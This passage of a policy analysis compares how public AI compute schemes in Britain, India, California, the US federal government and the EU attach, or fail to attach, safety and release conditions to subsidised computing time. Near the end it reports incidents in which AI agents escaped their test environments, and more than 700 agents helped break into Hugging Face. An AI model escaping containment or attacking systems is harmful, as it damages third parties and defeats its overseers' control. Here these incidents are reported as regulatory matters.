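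The ban on commercial gain also creates a problem for companies. UKRI invites them to apply and lists "early-stage development of AI products" among the work it supports, while the University of Bristol forbids "any commercial use" of Isambard-AI. In an NVIDIA blog post, the British AI minister describes public compute as powering the country's start-ups. Perhaps a company can do the research on Isambard-AI and develop the product later with its own money, but a company that always planned to sell the result would struggle to claim that its research was not for private gain. UKRI's award letters carry their own terms, which may settle the matter for individual firms. But as a general rule on what happens to models, the clause is hard to apply and does not distinguish harmless products from dangerous ones.

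### India's subsidised market

India's government programme, IndiaAI, approves private cloud companies as suppliers and pays part of the bill. It has no single machine comparable to Isambard-AI. Researchers, students, start-ups, small and medium-sized businesses, and government bodies can register. The programme's portal showed 197 end users on 4 June 2026. Some of these may be institutions with many people, so the number isn't comparable with NAIRR's count of projects.

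An applicant to IndiaAI logs in with a government digital identity and uploads documents, which an official verifies. The applicant then submits a project proposal covering the technical approach and expected impact, adds a draft bill based on a published rate list, and asks for a subsidy. If the project is approved, IndiaAI covers part of the bill and the user pays the supplier the rest. Users therefore pay part of the cost of every hour, unlike British academics on Isambard-AI. This gives them a reason not to request chips they don't need, but it also favours start-ups that already have investors.

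The portal automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU hours. Applicants must submit larger requests between the 1st and 25th of the month. A committee considers these and publishes a list of approved users around the 10th of the next month. An approval expires if the user doesn't start within 30 days.

IndiaAI lists "ethical and responsible AI deployment" among its aims, but the measures its portal mentions for ensuring security and proper use are restrictions on network addresses, multi-factor login, role-based access and regular audits. The first three keep unauthorised people out of an account. The audits could examine what the account holder is doing, though the portal presents them as a security measure. The application process described on the portal includes no step for testing a model or approving its release.

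Britain and India both look harder at larger requests, as GovAI recommended, but they look for different things:

| Scheme | Small allocation | Large allocation |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI's proposal for NAIRR (2022) | Description of the work, code of conduct, spot checks | Extended review, risk framework, policies on publication and use, possible audits |
| Britain's AIRR (2026) | Up to 10,000 GPU hours; staff review with no ethics criterion | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU hours; review by other applicants, with an ethics criterion |
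| IndiaAI (2026) | Under 5,000 GPU hours; automatic approval after registration | Over 5,000 GPU hours; committee approval |

The two government schemes carry out the reviews in the table before the project starts. Only GovAI's proposal includes terms on what happens to a large model afterwards.

### Compute reserved for safety research

A government can also promote AI safety by reserving compute for safety researchers. On 14 October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing resources worth $250 million to Britain over five years. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* reports that the resources will go to safety testing of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and to research on safeguards. They will support programmes at Oxford, Imperial College and University College London.

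Britain already had smaller versions of this policy. Isambard-AI's official purposes include AI safety research. In a policy paper, the UK government promises guaranteed compute for the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models. The Alignment Project, which the government set up with outside partners, offers grants and cloud compute to researchers who study how to make AI systems behave as people intend.

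Reserving compute in this way requires the recipient to do a certain kind of work, but imposes no duty about any model it later releases. The supplier can check this condition fairly easily when it chooses the projects, and a university team that wants to study safety has little reason to cheat. In this respect the policy is safer than the discounts on safety inputs in Jensen's model, where a racing firm could spend the savings on moving faster.

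However, "safety" is a loose description. CNA describes one of the beneficiaries, Oxford's BOLD programme, as developing approaches that help AI systems "learn, adapt and operate alongside people". Such work could make AI more capable as well as safer. Reserved compute may also replace money that the government would have spent on safety anyway, in which case total support for safety research rises by less than the value of the compute. The main limit is that reserving compute does not restrain other developers, who can ignore both the compute and the research it supports.

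### Are light terms enough?

The argument for light terms is strongest for small allocations. A Gateway award equals about five chips running continuously for three months. A funded start-up could probably rent that much from a cloud company, so a refusal would mostly hurt students and poorer institutions, whom public schemes exist to help. Experts who can judge the dangers of a model are scarce, and reviewing hundreds of projects about crop yields or telescope images would waste their time.

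Delay is a weaker argument, at least against reviewing plans on paper. India's committee takes about two to six weeks to decide on an application, depending on the day of the month it is submitted. UKRI, whose review is lighter, aims to give successful Gateway applicants access in about a month. Review by a committee therefore doesn't have to be much slower than review by one official. Auditing a trained model would take longer, but researchers could keep working while they waited for permission to release it.

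Relying on small allocations is risky because a team may start from a model that somebody else has already trained. Heim and Anderljung point out that adapting a large model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. A few thousand GPU hours won't produce a frontier model, but they could be enough to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model or to specialise it in a dangerous area of biology. An applicant might also split a large project to stay in the lower tier. UKRI doesn't limit how many Gateway applications a researcher can submit, although each must stand alone.

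A better form would ask every applicant which model the project starts from, whether the work involves any of a short list of dangerous subjects, and what will happen to the weights. Most applicants could answer in a minute, and an expert would need to review only the few worrying answers. For those projects, the original agreement could require tests before release or require the supplier to host the model. The application is the best time to set these conditions because the team still needs the chips.

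The evidence for either position is thin. NAIRR's growth from 600 teams to 800 projects shows that researchers want public compute, but it doesn't show whether any of their models caused harm. India's 197 users suggest that automatic approval is not enough to attract many users, perhaps because they still have to pay. On the other side, an ethics score in a British application measures how well the applicant writes about risks before the work begins, so it can't show that the resulting model is any safer.

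India could compare projects just below its 5,000-hour threshold, which nobody reviews individually, with those just above it, to see whether the committee's decisions change what teams build or release. UKRI could ask recipients of its large awards what happened to the model weights a year after the awards ended. Even a count of how many teams published their models, and how many tested them first, would help show whether the missing release terms matter in practice.

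## California's public cluster and US federal land: duties kept apart and duties attached

California has twice put a public computing cluster and safety duties for AI developers into one bill, and both times it kept the two legally separate. In January 2025 the Biden administration instead planned to lease federal land for AI data centres on terms that covered the security and testing of the models inside. Neither policy has supplied any compute so far, because California hasn't funded its cluster and President Trump revoked the federal order six months after Biden signed it. The comparison is therefore mostly between legal texts.

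### One cluster in two bills

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). A year later he signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Both bills plan CalCompute, a public cloud cluster meant to widen access to computing power and support research that benefits the public. The sections on CalCompute are nearly identical, but the duties on developers changed a great deal:

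| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, or fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties also require yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Written protocol and a means of shutting the model down, both before training | Published framework (large developers) |
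| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed with a public report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year | None required |
| Reporting of incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty on developers | 10% of the cost of training compute for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat, then 30% | $1 million per violation (large developers) |
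| Duties on cluster operators | Customer checks, records and a means of shutdown | None |

In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. SB 53 still uses the vetoed bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it replaces most of that bill's restraints with disclosure requirements.

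Neither trigger depends on where the compute comes from, so using CalCompute would not by itself create any duty under either bill.

SB 53's duties on developers also work independently of its public cluster, CalCompute. The duties are in California's business code, the cluster is in its government code, and only the cluster has to wait for funding. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says the law's requirements for developers took effect in 2026, while CalCompute remained a plan.

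The two halves of SB 53 seem to be connected for political reasons. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that had only two provisions, one of which was CalCompute. The cluster gives universities and start-ups something to gain from a bill that otherwise regulates the industry. This may help a bill pass, but it gives the state no leverage over anyone who later uses the cluster.

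### Who would cross the threshold on a public cluster?

Probably nobody. Nagar and Eaves estimate that the whole NAIRR pilot provided about 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2025, roughly the power of 5,000 H100 chips. A cluster of that size would need about ten months at full speed, with every other user locked out, to reach 10²⁶ operations. If a start-up somehow managed this, it would have to publish a report on its model and tell the state about serious incidents, but SB 53's civil penalty wouldn't apply unless the start-up and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue. (A large university might meet that test more easily than a start-up.)

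The harder case is a team that downloads a very large model and adapts it with a small allocation. The team is probably not a frontier developer under SB 53, because the definition of that term refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use". There is some doubt because the bill's definition of a frontier model counts the original training run as well as any later fine-tuning, which could be read to make everyone who adapts such a model a frontier developer. SB 1047 was clearer because it gave fine-tuning its own threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, about six times what the largest British award could deliver at full speed.

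Such a team could remove the model's safeguards and still fall below SB 1047's threshold and very likely outside SB 53. To restrain that team, California would have to use CalCompute's own terms of use or a law that doesn't depend on training compute.

### What SB 1047 asked of cluster operators

SB 1047 did use compute suppliers to check on developers, but the checks had nothing to do with subsidies. The rules applied to anyone operating a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second and very fast connections between its machines. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, reaching that threshold takes 100,000 chips, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI has. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days.

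The operator needed written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. It had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to check this information again each time the customer returned for that much compute. It also had to keep the IP addresses and times of the customer's logins, hold records of its checks for seven years, and show them to the state attorney general on request.

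Finally, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. This was the strongest requirement because it gave someone other than the developer the means to stop a model. But the bill did not say when the operator should do so. It also did not require the operator to refuse a customer that had no safety protocol, or to check whether a customer followed the one it had. The main effect of these requirements would have been to create records that the attorney general could use to investigate after something went wrong.

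The trigger was also vague, because even a modest number of chips is "sufficient" to train a covered model if the customer keeps them long enough, and the bill set no time limit. A customer could perhaps have avoided the checks by dividing a training run among several operators, so that none saw all of it. The fines for operators were small compared with the price of such a run, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations.

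These duties probably wouldn't have applied to CalCompute itself. It was unlikely to be large enough, and the duties fell on a "person", which the bill defined with a list of private organisations ending in "any other nongovernmental organization". A state agency doesn't fit that description. The University of California might, because its governing board, the Regents, is legally a corporation, and corporations are on the list. If the state had wanted its own cluster to set an example by following the duties, it would have needed to write them into the cluster's terms.

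### CalCompute without a budget

SB 53 sets up a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design CalCompute, but does not build it. The members are four people from universities and national laboratories, three from labour organisations, three from groups such as consumer advocates and ethicists, and four technical experts. The Government Operations Agency must send the consortium's report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, after which the consortium dissolves. The report must cover costs, possible funding sources, governance and existing computing facilities, and recommend terms of use and a process for choosing users and projects.

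All of this depends on the legislature appropriating money for it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a private group campaigning for the cluster, said on its website in 2026 that the state had not appointed any of the 14 members and could not do so without an appropriation. According to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026), CalCompute then received no money in a May review of the state budget.

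An independent group that had been working with the agency decided to go ahead anyway. Its director, Daniel Romo, told StateScoop that the agency "gave us their blessing". The group, the 2026 CalCompute Consortium, includes researchers from seven Californian universities and expects to publish a report by 1 January. But its members don't hold the 14 seats described in the law, so its report isn't automatically the one the law requires. The official entry for the required report, the Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, gives the same date as the deadline and showed no filing in August 2026. Unless the legislature has found money elsewhere, the deadline may not be binding, because it is in the same section of the law that depends on the appropriation.

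California could still attach conditions through the cluster's terms of use. Under SB 53, the cluster should promote the development and deployment of AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable". The law requires a process for choosing users but doesn't specify what that process should be. A consortium could recommend the release terms that Britain and India leave out, or decide that wide access matters more and ask only for a project description.

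In November 2026 the Government Operations Agency proposed a different role for CalCompute. According to StateScoop's account of the agency's report, independent researchers would use a publicly owned cluster to test advanced AI systems and look for security risks. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the money would come from a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. It also says that during his campaign, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute.

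Under this plan, the duties of large developers would help pay for compute, which researchers would use to check whether those developers' systems are safe. The cluster's users would take on no new duties. The idea is attractive, but the amount of money would depend on the amount of auditing that companies buy, and researchers can't test a closed model unless its developer also provides the weights or some other form of access. Romo supports independent testing but told StateScoop that it is a small part of what communities need from the cluster. If the cluster is small, whoever chooses its users will have to decide between safety testers and other applicants, such as a nonprofit that can't afford commercial AI.

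The same report recommends much stricter rules for developers. The California governor's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during training and deployment, and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. The proposals would revive the off switch from SB 1047 and add a requirement that the developer prove it works. They call for new legislation and rest on the state's general power to regulate companies, regardless of who supplies their chips.

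### Model testing as a term of a federal lease

On 14 January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, directing the Departments of Defense and Energy each to look for at least three federal sites where private companies could build data centres for training the most advanced models. The companies would lease the land, pay for construction and bring new clean power supplies. The aim was to have the data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027.

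The order combined security conditions with a safety condition. Tenants had to follow cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that protected model weights as well as buildings and equipment. They had to report who was financing the project, so that officials could look for foreign influence. Each tenant also had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the government's centre for testing advanced models, to collaborate on research and on evaluations of national-security and other significant risks.

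The evaluations covered models that a tenant developed, acquired, modified, ran or stored at the site. A model trained in Virginia would come under the agreement if the tenant later ran it on federal land, and a model trained on federal land would remain covered if the tenant moved it to Virginia. But the agreement did not cover models that were never at the site, so a company with data centres on both federal land and its own property could have kept its riskiest model outside the agreement by training and keeping it on its own property.

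The order also set no consequence for a bad result, such as a level of danger above which a tenant had to delay a release. A tenant that had cooperated with the evaluators could apparently have released the model anyway, unless its lease said otherwise. This is weaker than SB 1047, which would have forbidden the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Still, the government would have seen the model, which Britain's compute contracts do not guarantee.

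Land is better suited to continuing conditions than a grant of computing time is, because a developer can't move a data centre to escape the terms and the landlord can inspect the site throughout the lease. But large AI companies can build on private land, and will do so if a federal lease has too many conditions. A federal site therefore has to offer something scarce, such as a power connection or quicker permits, before its terms can influence a frontier developer.

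California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a federal lease required a company to keep an evaluation secret, the company might not have to publish a summary of it under SB 53.

### What remained after the revocation

Trump signed Executive Order 14318, on faster permits for data centres, on 23 July 2025. It revoked Biden's order but kept the policy of using federal land. The Interior and Energy Departments were to offer sites, and the Defense Department was to lease land on military bases. It also directed the Commerce Department to arrange financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify by its size, for instance if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, or by its value to national security. The order imposes no duty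 to test models or protect their weights.

A day later the Energy Department named four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. In the solicitations that followed, it asked companies to show that they could finance, build and power a data centre, and expected them to pay the costs, including eventual dismantling. The selection criteria it publicised concerned technical readiness, money and permits. Tenants must still follow the sites' security rules for nuclear facilities, but those rules are designed to keep out intruders and do little to protect the public from harm caused by a model.

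Biden had attached the model-testing term by executive order, so his successor could remove it without Congress. Signed leases would have been more durable because they would have made the tenants' promises contractual, although a later administration could have chosen not to enforce them.

### Can a grant bind work it does not pay for?

The conditions in Biden's order applied to activity at the federal site. A government could go further and require any developer that accepts public compute to test every model it makes, including models trained on the developer's own chips. US constitutional law allows many such conditions but limits those that restrict speech.

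The leading case is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2013. Congress had funded groups fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, on two conditions. They could not use the money to promote prostitution, and they had to have a policy explicitly opposing it. The groups challenged the second condition because they feared it would alienate the people they were trying to help and force them to censor their privately funded discussions.

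The Court struck down the condition six to two. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished between conditions that define what the government is paying for and conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. The government could refuse to pay for a message, but it couldn't require a group to adopt the government's view as its own. Justice Scalia dissented, arguing that a government may prefer partners who share its aims and that a group which disagrees can decline the money.

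Roberts admitted that the line is hard to draw, because a government can always describe the condition as part of the programme. The Court had drawn it in two earlier cases. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it let the government forbid abortion counselling within family-planning projects it funded, because the clinics could still offer counselling separately with other money. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), it struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants, because a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not have used the other 99% to broadcast editorials.

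The government has more freedom to attach conditions on conduct. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which a whole university could lose federal funds if its law school gave military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Court treated access for recruiters as conduct and noted that Congress could have required it directly. Civil rights law goes further. In 1984, the Court held that a ban on sex discrimination covered only the part of a college that received federal aid, but in 1988 Congress extended the ban to all of a college's operations.

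Suppose a federal agency gives a university lab compute to train a protein model. A duty to test that model before release would define the funded project and should be safe from such a challenge. A duty to keep the weights of all the lab's risky models on secure servers would apply outside the project, but it concerns conduct, and the civil rights example suggests that Congress could impose it. A duty to declare that publishing model weights is dangerous would almost certainly fail, for the same reason the policy on prostitution did. A ban on publishing the weights of models trained elsewhere would raise the disputed question of whether weights count as speech.

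The agency would also need authority from Congress for such terms, and a general power to make research grants is less likely to be enough for broader terms. Federal law can also limit a state's terms. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from firms that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, because the state was using its purchases to regulate a field that federal law already governed. If Congress passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI, California might find it easier to defend terms on what people do with CalCompute than terms on what those people do elsewhere.

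Duties that extend beyond the project are harder to check than to draft. The operator of a public cluster can see which programs run on its own machines, but it would need a right to audit the recipient's other computers to learn about models trained elsewhere, and few companies would grant that in exchange for a small allocation. Punishing a breach is also awkward, because the government can ask for unspent money back but not for computing time that a team has already used. A contract with such duties would need to state what the team must pay if it breaks them, and how many years they continue after the last GPU hour.

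## The European Union: public supercomputers and duties that begin at market release

The European Union comes closest to separating access from deployment rules in practice. One set of rules gives researchers and companies computing time on public machines. Another, the AI Act, puts duties on developers when they release a model or put an AI system to use. Those duties depend partly on how much compute went into a model, but not on who paid for that compute.

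### Free time on public machines

The EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). By April 2026 it had procured 12 machines and was overseeing 19 AI Factories, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). An AI Factory offers AI developers computing time and technical help.

Applicants respond to calls for proposals, and computing time awarded this way is free. Granted AI, a grant-listing service, says start-ups, smaller AI companies and eligible researchers pay nothing, while other industrial users pay for what they use. In the call for AI and data-intensive work, EuroHPC JU grants time for one year. Reviewers assess each proposal on its excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation.

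Under EuroHPC JU's general commitments, users of the AI Factories must acknowledge the machines in their publications, contribute to events that publicise the work, and submit a report when they finish. Individual calls can add conditions. The general commitments help show what the public got for its money but, like Bristol's terms for Isambard-AI, they don't require anyone to test a model before releasing it.

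EuroHPC estimates that its most powerful machine, JUPITER in Germany, is equivalent to about 24,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the whole machine would take nearly five days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold for the most demanding duties. Users share the machine, so few are likely to reach that threshold.

### Conditions at the planned gigafactories

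That may change with the next generation of sites. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) invites companies to build seven gigafactories. Four would eventually have the equivalent of at least 75,000 H100 chips, and the other three at least 100,000. At the same assumed speed, 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. The tender also calls for operators to try to give public customers a single large block of chips when they need one to train a very large model.

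Each project must comply with the AI Act and EU data protection law. This mostly repeats existing duties, although it may also give the public authorities a contractual remedy. The tender's minimum requirements cover energy, computing capacity and European control of the site, but not testing a customer's model before its release.

The tender is much stricter about who the customers are. The operator must screen access requests across the whole site, including any part that a large American cloud company rents and resells. The operator also needs prior approval from a public governance body for any deal with a non-EU customer that might raise concerns about European security or strategic interests. That body also monitors the types of users on the site. These are continuing security conditions, much like the American rules on who may use exported chips.

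The EU plans to help customers comply with the AI Act. The services it wants to buy from the gigafactories include safety guardrails and tools for auditing a system against the act. A small company or public office could use these without hiring its own specialists. This lowers the cost of compliance but does not make compliance a condition of access.

The EU would have limited leverage to impose further conditions on gigafactories. It expects each one to cost at least €4–5 billion, and it can contribute no more than 17% of the spending on computing equipment. The companies must find most of the money themselves, so they would probably resist any condition that deterred their commercial customers. Conditions would be easier to attach to the share of computing time that public authorities buy and distribute.

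### What triggers the AI Act

The act distinguishes a model from a system, which combines one or more models with the other parts that make them useful, such as an interface or access to a company's files. A developer, which the act calls a provider, "places on the market" a model or system when it first supplies it in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. It "puts into service" a system when it supplies the system to a customer for first use or first uses the system itself.

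Duties on general-purpose models begin when the provider first makes the model available on the EU market, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's summary of European Commission guidance. The guidance isn't binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission will base its enforcement on it.

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. One chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 28,000 hours to do that much training, so a start-up with a fairly large public award of computing time could easily exceed that threshold. Companies that adapt someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, and their duties then cover only the modification.

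Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), a news report on the act's enforcement, lists the basic duties, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The provider must write technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model about its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. Models already on the market by that date have a transition period.

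The provider of a model above the 10²⁵ threshold for presumed systemic risk must also test the model, including by deliberately trying to misuse it; reduce the risks it finds; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the machines that hold it from attack. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can extend these duties to smaller models that are comparably capable.

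One duty can apply before release. Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and it may learn this while the model is still training.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out ways to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

### One model, four outcomes

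Suppose a European start-up uses an AI Factory to train a language model with 5 × 10²³ operations. This makes it a general-purpose model well below the threshold for systemic risk. The start-up finishes in January 2027 and has four options:

| What the start-up does | Duties on the model | Duties on the system built from it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it for scientific research | None | None |
| Uses it only inside the firm | Depends on the use, and partly disputed | Depends on the use; the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 if it screens the firm's own job applicants |
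| Publishes the weights under an open licence | Copyright policy and training summary, from the day of release | None from publishing the weights alone |
| Sells it as a hiring tool | All the basic duties, from the day of sale | High-risk duties, from 2 December 2027 |

Research has two exemptions. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service. Article 2(6) exempts a model or system that its maker "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research. The words "specifically" and "sole" make the second exemption narrow. A start-up that wants to learn from its model this year and sell it next year has more than one purpose, so it can rely only on the exemption for work before release.

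Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, uses the EU's chemicals regulation to work out what counts as "scientific" research, since that regulation, like the AI Act, treats scientific and product research differently. It defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions and in small quantities, and product research as work to develop or improve something for sale. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be scientific research, while finding a way to use GPUs more efficiently would be product research. Pistillo admits that the analogy has limits, because scientific research can be large in scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery about how models work may later be used in a product.

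If the start-up publishes its weights, it is supplying the model commercially even though nobody pays. A university might have a better argument that its release isn't commercial, but that depends on the circumstances. Under an open licence, the provider can be exempt from some of the documentation, but not from the copyright policy or the training summary, and there is no exemption for a model with systemic risk. If the start-up had used more than 10²⁵ operations to train the model, it would have to test it and report serious incidents like any closed developer, although protecting the weights from theft would serve little purpose once anyone can download them.

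If the start-up sells its model for hiring decisions, it takes on two sets of duties, because a provider that builds its own model into a product is responsible for both the model and the product, PPC Land reports. The act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so the start-up will have to manage the tool's risks, check the quality of its data, make human oversight possible and assess whether the tool conforms to the act before selling it. The employer's duties include assigning competent people to oversee the tool.

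But an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force in July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review, they now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need EU safety approval. If the start-up begins selling in January 2027, its customers could use the tool on job applicants for almost 11 months before these duties apply. Data protection and discrimination law would still apply until then.

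As in California, the main advantage of this design is that small companies using free compute face the same rules as richer competitors that buy their own chips. The disadvantage is that EuroHPC's general commitments give it no say in what happens to a model that turns out to be dangerous, although it collects a report on each project.

### Models that never leave the company

Using the model only inside the firm is the hardest case, and it matters far more for large AI companies than for a start-up with a public grant. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. He also cites a 2026 report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

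An internal model can also be more dangerous than the version customers get. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their own staff versions that comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model change its code or start training runs, which it would never let a public chatbot do. If such a model helps design its successor, a mistake could affect later products before any regulator has seen either model.

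On the narrower of two possible readings of the act, duties on a general-purpose model begin only at release. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who place systems on the market or put them into service, but for models it mentions only placing on the market. The act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company whose model helps its engineers train the next one could argue that this use counts as development.

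On the broad reading, the company has already put a system into service. Staff usually use a model connected to an interface, a code library and various tools, which together form a system, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, part of the act's introductory text, a model built into its provider's own system should count as placed on the market once that system is in service. Pistillo finds this the most persuasive argument for covering internal models, and Kwon and Casper largely agree. The Commission's guidance supports them, since its examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes.

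Under the same recital, however, the duties on models should not apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes the same exception. If the start-up uses its model to summarise staff meetings, it probably has no duties. If it uses the model to screen its own job applicants, it affects their rights. If engineers use the model to write the code for the firm's main product, the answer depends on what "essential" means. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so a frontier developer would find it harder to use this exception.

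The broad reading seems better for a frontier model that employees in the EU use every day. On the narrow reading, as Pistillo points out, the act could cover a modest internal system built on a specialised model while leaving out a much more capable one built on a general-purpose model. But the broad reading relies heavily on Recital 97, and recitals can only help interpret the articles of an EU law, not override them. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a generous reading of the research exemption, and a company's lawyers could use it against the broad reading here. They could also point out that if internal use counts as "placing on the market", that phrase differs little from "putting into service".

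Even the broad reading has a geographical limit. If an American company uses a model solely in California, the act applies only if the system's output is used in the EU, for example if the company sends the model's research results to its staff in Paris. Much of the most advanced internal work could therefore stay outside the act.

### What the regulator can see

Even if the act covers an internal model, the regulator still has to find out that the model exists. Kwon and Casper point out that under the code of practice, companies send detailed reports on a model's abilities and test results when they place it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, the regulator mainly gets the company's safety framework, which describes its procedures in general terms.

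Internal models also change constantly. A company might retrain one on its own code in one month and connect it to new tools in the next. The code of practice requires a new assessment when the model's abilities change materially, but the company judges what is material. It could treat each small change as immaterial even if together they make the model much more capable. For a model it later releases, the company must consider risks over the whole period of development, but the Commission may learn the details only at the end.

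California's SB 53 handles this better in one respect, because it requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from their own use of frontier models and to send the state a confidential summary every quarter. Kwon and Casper object that the state gets only summaries, which it can't independently check, and that the law doesn't define when internal use becomes "extensive". Still, the summaries give officials a reason to ask questions about a model that nobody outside the company has used.

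Public compute suppliers could give Europe some of the missing information. The operator of a gigafactory will know which customers have enough chips for long enough to pass 10²⁵ operations, and it could tell the Commission before training ends. Customers already have to notify the Commission, so this would add no new safety duty for them and would only make them less likely to forget. These reports would not cover companies that train on their own chips abroad.

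### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Its AI Office does this work and also oversees systems that a company builds on its own model. The AI Office would therefore oversee the start-up's hiring tool, but national authorities would usually supervise a tool that another firm built on the start-up's model.

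The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and monitoring after release. It sent the other set to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

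The EU has also begun to enforce a rule that depends on what a system does. Since 2 December 2026, the act has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission used its powers under a separate law on online platforms to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services.

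The Commission's most pointed questions so far concern models that were still being tested. On 6 November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In one, more than 700 agents running on OpenAI models helped break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, asked how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe, and said formal investigations could follow.

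Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the act requires, so the duty to report has already given the office some information about what happens before release. But she said the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing, and they can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

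## US chip export rules: from country limits to control of remote use

The United States puts far more conditions on AI chips than the European Union puts on computing time, and the conditions keep changing. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set limits on how many chips most countries could buy. It dropped them four months later, and the government then negotiated large sales one at a time. Since November 2026, BIS has also controlled whom a foreign data centre may serve with chips it already has.

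### Limits by country

BIS published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, five days before President Biden left office. Until then, exporters of advanced AI chips needed licences mostly for sales to China, other countries under US arms embargoes, and much of the Middle East. The rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world but relaxed it depending on where the buyer was based.

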